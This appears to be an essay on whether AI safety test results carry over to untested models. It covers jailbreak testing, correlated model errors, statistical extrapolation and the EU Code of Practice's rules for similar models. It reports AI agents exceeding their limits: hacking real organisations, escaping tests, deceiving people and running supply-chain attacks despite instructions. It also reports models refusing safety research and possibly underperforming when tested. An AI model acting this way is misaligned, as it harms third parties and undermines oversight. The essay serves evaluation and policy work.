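A safety claim is more likely to hold across models if it is easy to satisfy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has examined. The British government's summary of this work, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies across companies. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. A skilled attacker will therefore probably be able to get round the next model's safeguards eventually, but how long that will take is much harder to predict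 from other models.

Uniform results can also hide different behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. However, two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. A regulator who recorded only "no sabotage" would not distinguish a model that did the work honestly from one that refused it.

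### Whether safety is one trait

A regulator could judge a model's overall safety from a few results if models that behave well on one safety test usually behave well on others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for this pattern in 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three was strictness about refusing, which included a fault: models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A second factor, based partly on TruthfulQA, had almost no correlation with strictness.

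*Pressure Reveals Character* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, cohere into a general factor, much as capabilities do. Both results may be right for their own tests. The eight benchmarks came from different researchers and used different scoring rules, whereas one framework covered all 37 behaviours, and posing and grading questions in the same way can make results look more alike.

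A comparison by Wang, Han and colleagues shows that a single safety score can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour, identifying only 4% correctly. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model can get a high score without refusing anything.

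Their study also shows how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A pattern found in ten models may therefore not hold for another.

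### Wrong in the same way

Two models with equal scores may fail on different questions, or on the same questions in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

Their largest data set had 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which includes many commercial models, the rate was 60%, compared with about 33% by chance.

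Kim and colleagues then asked which pairs of models were most alike. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with 60% for two average models from different companies.

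This is some of the best evidence that frontier models from different companies are alike in ways their scores don't show. If the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes, an error that evaluators find in several of them is quite likely to turn up in another. A second model checking the first one's work may also miss a hazard that the first overlooked. But the mistakes in this study were wrong answers to exam questions, which don't show that blackmail or deception recurs in the same way.

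The finding also matters for how researchers measure safety, because many studies use one language model to grade others. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Using the same judge for every model could therefore make the models look more alike than they are. Wang and Han's group checked for this by regrading their misconduct and jailbreak tests with a different model, which ranked the tested models in almost the same order.

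### Gaps between frontier models

Two results from AISI in 2026 show how much the most advanced models can differ on a single test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a hacking exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later simulated exercise, some models carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

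The 17 actions are weaker evidence than they look, because most came from one long line of activity by one agent. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable to Mythos 5 about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The models probably do differ, but 17 to 2 is not a good measure of how much.

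The simulation results are easier to compare because they are rates. The average for the three OpenAI models would be about 12%, which describes none of them. "Frontier models rarely do this" would have been a fair summary of GPT-5.5 but a poor one of the model two releases later. Small tests could also have made the models look more alike than they were. A model that attacks in 6.3% of runs has about a 52% chance of completing ten runs without attacking, so an evaluator who ran only ten could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked as rarely as GPT-5.5.

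OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. It also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The company has an interest in the result, but the two rankings needn't conflict. Most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI set a hacking task and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. A claim that one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the task, even when both models come from the same company. Both organisations also acknowledge a weakness in their tests, since a model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested.

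AISI has since run almost exactly the test in our running example. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the exercise, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A set-up error gave the two Astra models more internal access than AISI had intended, which made the exercise easier, so the perfect scores overstate what they could do from outside. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not predict the results of newer models from the same developer, let alone those of the whole category.

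### The incidents of 2026

AISI's exercise was one of several tests in which agents accessed real systems without permission. In July 2026, Help Net Security recounts, Hugging Face revealed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal tests. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another outside tester disclosed cases involving the two companies' models on 4 August, the day AISI announced its findings. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

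Two companies trained the models separately and several organisations ran the tests, yet the agents behaved similarly. This suggests that advanced agents may share a tendency to exceed the limits set for them when a task is hard. AISI's explanation is consistent with that. Its agents kept looking for ways to reach their goal, and some of those ways involved deceiving people, although nobody had told them to.

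However, these incidents are far from independent. Anthropic's agents could reach the outside world because of a mistake in a third party's testing environment. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and errors in some of its instructions led them to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted area. OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cases both came from the AISI exercise, so they are weaker evidence of a recurring problem than two cases from unrelated tests would be.

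The faulty set-up can't be the whole explanation. AISI reports that some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. In the later simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on simulated internet targets.

The conditions did not produce the behaviour in every model. AISI's exercise covered seven models in 122 runs. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took none of the 19 actions in their 44 runs. AISI's summary doesn't make clear whether these five were unwilling or unable to take them. An agent that can't write convincing malicious code or keep up a false identity has little chance to show a tendency to do so. If the five models were unable, more capable models may start to show the behaviour without any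 change in their inclinations.

A list of incidents can't provide a rate, because uneventful tests usually aren't reported. AISI's count does give one, 10 runs out of 122, but only for one exercise with the developers' filters off. The incidents do justify assuming that any new frontier agent given a difficult hacking task and an internet connection might attack outside systems, and containing it accordingly. They don't show how often the next model would attack, or whether it would do anything similar in ordinary use, such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet.

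### What makes models alike

Compute, developer, architecture, training method and shared data could all explain why models resemble one another. Studies that compare existing models can test only the factors that differ between them. Almost every leading language model is a transformer trained on a large amount of internet text. That might explain why all of them are open to jailbreaks, but comparing them with one another can't show whether it does.

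Compute is the easiest factor to test because it is a single number and varies widely between models. It predicts hazardous knowledge well across a wide range of model sizes but predicts conduct poorly. Part of its effect could come from the age of the models, because newer models usually have more compute and better training.

In these studies, the developer is the best predictor of a model's conduct, but that hardly explains the conduct. A company's models usually share much of their data, code, post-training methods and safety policy, and any of these might be why Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than Mistral's. The change between Gemini generations suggests that the cause of such differences can change within one company, which fits training method better than any permanent trait of the developer. It doesn't prove that training method is the cause, since Google may have changed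 the data and architecture at the same time.

The architecture effect that Kim and colleagues report has a similar problem. Many open models share a base model, so two with the same architecture may also share most of their weights and data. The study's main regression also doesn't include training data as a factor. Accurate models from different companies could plausibly make the same mistakes because they share data, or because their developers copy methods, which would make the models a historical kind in Millikan's sense. But the most accurate models could also converge simply because their remaining errors are on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer.

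Researchers could isolate the effect of training method more cleanly than that of any other factor, by training copies of one base model in different ways. Comparisons of released models isolate it less well. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, for instance, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48 and its non-reasoning V3.2 scored 0.52, but the gap might reflect reasoning training or any other difference between the two.

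Outsiders often can't tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that, on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An evaluator who tested both, treating them as models from separate developers, would have learned little from the second that the first hadn't already shown.

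## How much tested models say about an untested one

Unrelated models are a useful starting point for working out how much evidence is lost when tested models are related, because the calculation for them is easy.

### Twelve failures to break in

Suppose evaluators have now tested twelve models above 10^25 FLOP, and none could break into a well-defended network. Let p be the share of all models in the category that can. If the twelve were independent random draws from the category, the chance of twelve failures would be (1 − p)^12. That is about 1 in 4,000 if half the category has the ability and 28% if a tenth has it, so the results almost rule out a half but fit a tenth quite well. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which twelve failures would happen only 5% of the time:

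upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

Surgeons have the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives an approximation for this case. After n operations without the complication, the upper bound on its risk is about 3/n. For twelve models without a failure, the bound would be 25%, but the approximation is only meant for samples above 30.

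Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next model has the ability. If s of n tested models had it, the estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2). If none of twelve had it, the estimate is 1/14, or about 7%.

The two figures are compatible. They differ mostly because the 22% is a cautious limit on the share of capable models, while the 7% is an average over all possible shares, weighted by how plausible each one is after the tests. Like the conventional bound, Laplace's rule treats the models as independent draws once p is fixed, but it also assumes that every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely before testing. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the share is below 21%, close to the conventional bound of 22%.

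Laplace's starting assumption is hard to defend. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives a probability of 3.8% for the next model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions about an event that has never occurred, and recommends using whatever information one has instead.

That information makes a big difference. Two regulators might both start by giving any model a 40% chance of being able to break in. The first suspects that models are much alike, so probably either most can or most can't. The second is nearly certain that about 40% of models can. After twelve models are tested and fail, the first's estimate might fall to 3% and the second's only to 36%. (These figures use beta distributions with parameters 0.4 and 0.6 for the first regulator, and 40 and 60 for the second.)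 Their estimates differ because they disagree about how uniform the category is, which is Goodman's question about the bags of marbles, and twelve failures can't resolve that disagreement.

All these figures assume that the test detects the ability whenever a model has it. If the test catches only half the capable models, 22% is the upper limit on the share that evaluators would catch, and the true share could be as high as 44%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, recommends measuring the detection rate on a reference model known to have the ability. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. Even a reported rate would be too high if the model under test, unlike the reference model, detected the test and underperformed.

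Whether 7% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, a regulator who thinks wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one should clear a model only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. By Laplace's rule, that would take 99 tested models with no successes. Lowering the conventional upper bound to 1% would take 299. Evaluators can write more test prompts, but they can't produce the 287 additional frontier models needed to reach that bound.

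### Twelve models from four developers

Now suppose the twelve models come from four developers, three from each. If one of a developer's models lacks the ability, its other two probably do as well, so the second and third failures add less than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 3 models per developer and a correlation of ρ = 0.7 between models from the same developer, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The twelve models then provide about as much information as 12 / 2.4 = 5 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

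The four equal groups and the 0.7 are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect. Other values of ρ give these results:

| Assumed correlation within a developer | Effective number of models | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

Kaur points out that putting an effective number into the formula for independent draws is a rough shortcut, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly. With ρ = 0.7, that model gives an upper bound of about 42%, which is close to the shortcut's result.

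The calculation also treats the four developers as independent, which is a bigger problem. The closest measurements are of mistakes on ordinary tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to judge product labels for online shops and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The first figure is lower than the assumed 0.7, but the second is well above zero. If both applied to our twelve models, the average correlation over all pairs would be about 0.37 and the effective number would drop to 2.3. The upper bound would be 72% by the shortcut, or about 61% by a beta-binomial model with that average correlation.

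In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much the same with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their majority verdict contained only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be below one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they work independently.

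Developers' models could also differ more, or less, in their ability to break into networks than in their mistakes on sentences and shop labels. But the studies give little reason to assume independence, and without it the twelve failures are weaker evidence about the category than the 45% suggests.

The same correlation makes the failures stronger evidence about a developer's next model. Suppose we knew that a fifth of all models could break in, and that the correlation within a developer was 0.7. After three of Alder's models failed, the chance that its fourth could break in would be 2.5% under the beta-binomial model. The chance would still be 20% for a model from a developer whose models nobody has tested.

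To make these corrections, evaluators need to know which models are related, so developers would have to disclose which base model each product started from, what data it shares with others and whether it learned from another model's answers. Two Llama models that Kim and colleagues examined chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, apparently because one builds on the other. An evaluator who knows this can count them as little more than one model. In a preliminary review of nine published safety reports, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials.

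### One model, several reference classes

So far "above 10^25 FLOP" has been the group from which the models come. The untested thirteenth model belongs to many other groups too. It is general-purpose, it comes from a particular developer, and that developer trained it for agent tasks. Suppose there is a longer record of tests in which some models succeeded. The figures are invented, and the groups overlap:

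| Class | Models tested | Able to break in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Trained for agent tasks | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Same developer | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Each row correctly summarises the record, but the four rows give four different chances for the same model. This is the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main accounts of probability have versions of it, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. His remedy is to treat all probability as conditional. The thirteenth model then has a probability of being able to break in given that it is above 10^25 FLOP, and one given its developer, but no single unconditional probability. He concedes that this doesn't settle which probability someone should act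 on.

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works when classes nest, but here neither "same developer" nor "trained for agent tasks" contains the other. Combining all four descriptions might leave only one tested model, or none. Even five models are too few to be reliable, because if all five failed a test, as many as 45% of the models in the class could still pass it.

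A more cautious rule is to keep the broader class's figure unless the narrower class clearly differs from it. Samples this small rarely show a clear difference. Four successes out of eight could easily come from a group with a true share of 25%, so someone following the rule would ignore agent training even if it doubled the danger.

Statisticians often adjust a small class's figure towards that of a larger one. If an analyst gives the 25% for models above 10^25 FLOP the same weight as ten tested models, the estimate for the developer with no successes out of five is 2.5 / 15, or about 17%. The choice of ten is again a judgement about how alike one developer's models are.

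The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose reference classes with the criteria statisticians use to choose between statistical models, which reward a close fit to the data and penalise complexity. This could work for the invented record, but not for our original twelve failures. With those, every class has a share of zero and fits perfectly, so the choice depends only on the complexity penalty, which favours the broadest class whether or not it is a good one.

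The remaining option is to choose features that affect the property in question. Agent training is a good candidate for break-ins. The developer is a better one for conduct, because conduct differed so much between developers in the tests of blackmail and jailbreaks. This is probably the best approach, but it requires knowing what affects the property, which a table of test results doesn't show.

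Even within a very narrow class of models, one inference from tested to untested models can hold while another fails. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied small Pythia models in four sizes, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting state. He looked for attention heads (components that link a token to other tokens) that focus on the token just before. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so the finding may not hold for frontier models. Trott also finds no clear principle for deciding what would count as a representative sample of language models.

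Developers could make it easier to choose a class by reporting the training compute, amount of agent training, release date and base model of every model they test. They would have to include models they never released, because a record of released models leaves out any that a developer withheld for being dangerous.

### Exchangeability and a category with no top

Laplace's rule requires models to be *exchangeable*, though not identical. This means that, for the question asked, swapping one model for another would not change what we expect. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that we can treat an unlimited series of exchangeable cases as independent draws with an unknown frequency, as the rule requires.

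Someone who believes that thirteen models are exchangeable, and learns that exactly one of them can break into networks, should put the chance that it is the newest at 1 in 13, or about 8%. Most people who follow AI would put it much higher, because developers build new models to outdo the old ones, so they don't really believe the models are exchangeable. They would have been right about the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra got through and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

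Clustering also breaks exchangeability, since replacing one of Alder's models with a competitor's changes what we should expect of Alder's next one. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own models were not independent draws, because they shared training text, ancestry through distillation and similar post-training, and that they were not representative of language models in general. The study therefore concentrates on how much its models agreed and how each one changed between conditions.

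It is often reasonable to make the weaker assumption that models from the same developer and year, and of similar size, are close to exchangeable, even if the whole category is not. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size agree more on their errors, which is slight evidence that models within a size band are more alike than models across the full range. But this helps only if evaluators have tested other models in the new model's band.

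That is hard to guarantee because the legal category has no upper limit. A model trained with 10^28 FLOP would belong to it, even though that is 1,000 times the threshold and 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Suppose our twelve models all lie between 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Their twelve failures fit both the hypothesis that no model of any size can break in and the hypothesis that every model above 10^27 FLOP can, just as emeralds examined before Goodman's date fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue.

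Because all twelve models failed, their results don't show how success changes with size. If a few had succeeded, mostly the larger ones, an analyst could fit a curve and extend it. The developer of the 10^28 model could forecast its performance better by training smaller models with the same recipe and testing them, much as companies already use small training runs to forecast prediction error. The regulator would need those results, and would then be relying on the training recipe instead of the general-purpose AI category.

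A regulator has good reason to set no upper compute limit for the category, because the largest models would otherwise escape the duties attached to it. But an evaluator can limit a safety generalisation to models trained with between 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The extrapolator's circle

A regulator who wants to go beyond the tested range has to show that the new model resembles the tested ones in whatever matters for break-ins. The philosopher Daniel Steel described the difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. We extrapolate when we can't study the target properly, but to know that the target is similar enough, we may need the knowledge that the extrapolation was supposed to supply. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. For AI models, testing the thirteenth directly is the surest way to find out whether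 it resembles the other twelve in its ability to break into networks, but that test makes extrapolating from the twelve unnecessary.

We could assume that an untested model is similar to the tested ones unless we know of a relevant difference. Steel calls this simple induction, and Trott notes that it makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the untested model. A developer could then strengthen the case for extrapolating to its model by publishing nothing about it.

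Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important only if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. Differences in digestion, for example, can affect whether a substance is toxic. By this standard, a new model's practice with software tools is relevant to break-ins, but its skill at poetry is not. Applying the standard requires finding out which features are responsible. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several recent methods from econometrics fail at this step, because they need so much information about the target that one could use that information to work out the effect directly.

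Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats but did not in mice, and a controlled trial in people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared the steps by which each species processes the poison. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better guide to humans. The researchers did not need to observe the whole path from poison to tumour in a person. Steel advises comparing the stages where an important difference is most likely, preferably late ones, because earlier differences will often show up there.

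An evaluator could divide a break-in into finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network unnoticed. If the twelve models all failed at writing the code, a short test of the thirteenth on that stage would be informative. If that model also fails, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't complete a break-in that depends on such code. It might still get in without the code by tricking an employee into revealing a password, so the comparison holds only for the route the evaluator had in mind.

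Developers would have to report results for each stage, since an overall result of "failed" doesn't show which stage the model failed at. They would also have to let evaluators run the short test on the new model.

### When a result can be transported

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out what someone must assume to carry a causal finding from one population to another. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, they can take the result for each age group and reweight it by New York's ages:

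P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

In this formula, y is the outcome and z is age. The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, and the star marks the new population.

A version for AI models needs a diagram with three boxes, labelled "refusal training", "agent training" and "helps with break-ins". Arrows run from the first two boxes to the third, because both kinds of training affect whether a model helps. Pearl and Bareinboim then add a small square pointing at anything that may work differently in the new population. Here a single square points at "agent training", since the new models have had more of it. Leaving "helps with break-ins" without a square makes the crucial assumption that two models with the same refusal and agent training respond alike, whether they are old or new.

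Suppose that, after refusal training, models with little agent training help with 2% of break-in requests and models with a lot help with 20%. If nine of the twelve tested models had little agent training and three had a lot, the average is 6.5%. If three-quarters of a new generation have had a lot, the average rises to 15.5%, even though refusal training works the same way as before. Using the 6.5% figure for the new generation would give less than half the true rate.

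Reweighting works here because holding both kinds of training fixed leaves no path from the square to the outcome. If the new models also had an unfamiliar kind of post-training that changed how they respond to requests, a second square would point directly at "helps with break-ins", and reweighting by agent training would not be enough.

It also matters that z is agent training itself and not a stand-in for it. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that researchers record language skill instead of age. People with the same language skill may be much older in one city than the other, so the results for each skill level no longer carry over. Training compute has a similar weakness as a stand-in for capability, because the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

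A regulator who knows only that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has no grounds for leaving out any of the squares, which mark the variables where the populations may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that when every variable has a square, nothing learned about one population can be applied to the other. Stronger assumptions would help, such as that more compute never reduces the ability to break in, but someone would have to defend them. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

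For the refusal example, developers would have to train copies of a model with and without refusal training, at several levels of agent training, and report the results for each level separately. They would also have to disclose how much agent training the new model had and explain why no other difference between it and the tested models affects the outcome. Only developers could run such an experiment at frontier scale, and it would be expensive. If they used small models instead, they would also have to argue that the results hold for large ones. If the new model had ten times as much agent training as any model in the experiment, the formula would require a rate that nobody had measured.

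## Carrying a safety finding to a similar or modified model

To reuse a safety finding, a provider can argue that a new model is no more dangerous than a specific model it has already assessed, which is stronger than pointing to a category. Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out rules for this argument. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives providers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties.

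The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so any two models it covers already share a legal category. That is not enough to carry a safety finding from one to the other, because Appendix 2 requires evidence about the two particular models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (Anthropic's names for its small, medium and large models) at the same time. The company demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet.

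### The conditions in Appendix 2

Suppose Alder has assessed its large model for the risk of cyberattacks and now wants to release a smaller one. The comparison between the two models covers one systemic risk at a time, so the smaller model could qualify on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons. It also covers one version of each model, so Alder can't compare a heavily filtered version of the small model with the large one and then apply the result to an unfiltered version of the small model.

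The large model counts as a *safe reference model* if it meets three conditions:

1. Alder has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code's publication.
2. Alder has enough visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (the tools and access available to it).
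3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a provider has enough visibility into its own models. It makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the provider has everything needed to assess that model fully, including its parameters. In practice, this excludes nearly all comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

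The small model then counts as a *similarly safe or safer model* if it meets three further conditions:

1. After the usual process of identifying risks, Alder foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The small model scores no higher than the large one, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant benchmark of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk. These can be light-weight tests, but they must be state of the art. Alder may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
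3. Alder knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Alder must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the small model qualifies, several duties no longer apply.

| Duty | When it falls away |
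|---|---|
| Having independent outsiders evaluate the model | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each such risk |
| Sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
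| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe |
| Publishing a summary of the provider's safety framework | Only if all the provider's models are similarly safe |

Alder still has to identify risks, evaluate the model itself, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains how the two models meet each condition. The exemption therefore mostly removes the right of independent evaluators and the public to look for differences between the models, although they are the people most likely to find one that Alder has missed.

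A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risk was not acceptable. Alder then has six months, a long time in this field, to find another reference for the small model or complete everything it skipped. The small model can stay on sale in the meantime, but Alder's other duties continue. A serious incident involving a similar model, which by the Code's definition includes a reference model, is a ground for updating the small model's report. If Alder no longer finds the small model's risk acceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, before proceeding.

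### The argument behind the exemption

Put as an argument, the rule looks like this:

1. The reference model's risk is acceptable.
2. The new model scores no higher on general and risk-specific benchmarks.
3. Risk does not rise as those scores fall.
4. No difference in propensities, safeguards or anything else makes the new model materially riskier.
5. So the new model's risk is acceptable.

The first premise depends on the provider's own judgement. The AI Office must have received the reference model's report, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office to have agreed with it. Whether a model's risk is acceptable also depends on how people use it. A small model is usually cheaper to run, so it may attract many more users, including more who want to carry out an attack. If ten similarly safe models each had an independent 1% chance of contributing to a serious attack, the chance that at least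 one did would be about 10%. The combined risk would rise much less if the small models only took customers from the large one.

The third premise is plausible when the danger comes from what a model lets an attacker do. If the large model can't find a weakness in a well-defended network, a sibling that is worse at the same skills probably can't either. The premise is much less plausible when the danger comes from a model's own conduct. For example, the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tests, though not in AISI's hacking test. Sol would very probably still pass the benchmark condition if Astra were the reference. A weaker agent can also do damage through incompetence, such as by deleting the wrong files.

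A low score might also mean that the model refused the questions or deliberately underperformed. The Code addresses this by requiring evaluators to use good tools and prompts to elicit what a model can do, and to minimise the risk of deception. This supports the second premise more than the third, because better elicitation makes the score a better measure of capability but not a measure of conduct.

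The fourth premise is the weakest, because Appendix 2 requires only that the provider know of no important difference. A provider that has barely tested the small model's propensities will know of few differences. Suppose one in five such models behaves materially differently, and a good test would detect this 80% of the time with no false alarms. After a clean test, the chance of a difference falls from 20% to about 5%. Without the test it stays at 20%, but either way the provider can truthfully report no known difference. The rule therefore relies on what Steel calls simple induction.

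Alder must still run its own evaluations, but the Code says these cover a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which gives a provider some choice about what to test. Appendix 2 requires scores for capability but not for propensity. An easy improvement would be to require providers to run the same behavioural tests on both models and report how large a difference would have to be for the tests to detect it.

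METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar inference to carry over a finding of danger. It lists three models whose developers took precautions because the models might have reached a biological-weapons threshold: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A new model that performs similarly on benchmarks used as proxies for biological risk would fall in the same risk tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, showed otherwise. These benchmarks might be no better than those a provider uses under Appendix 2, but a mistaken inference here leads a company to adopt safeguards it doesn't need, while a mistake under Appendix 2 can leave a dangerous model without outside testing.

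### Sixty-two per cent against sixty

The second premise looks like the easiest to check, but benchmark scores are noisy. Suppose Alder gives each model 200 questions about hacking, and the large model gets 62% right and the small one 60%. If the two sets of questions are independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 9.6 percentage points

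The small model could therefore be from about 12 points worse to about 8 points better. To reduce the margin to 2 points, Alder would need about 4,600 questions for each model. Lightweight benchmarks rarely have that many, and a test that takes an agent hours per task must use far fewer.

A more capable model can pass by chance. If the small model's true score were 67% and the large model's 62%, the small model would still score no higher on 200 questions about 16% of the time. An equally capable model will often fail, because the Code requires all its scores to be no higher. It has a roughly even chance of passing on one benchmark, but without any tolerance it would pass all of ten independent benchmarks less than 1% of the time. A provider will therefore need some tolerance, but the Code doesn't define "negligible".

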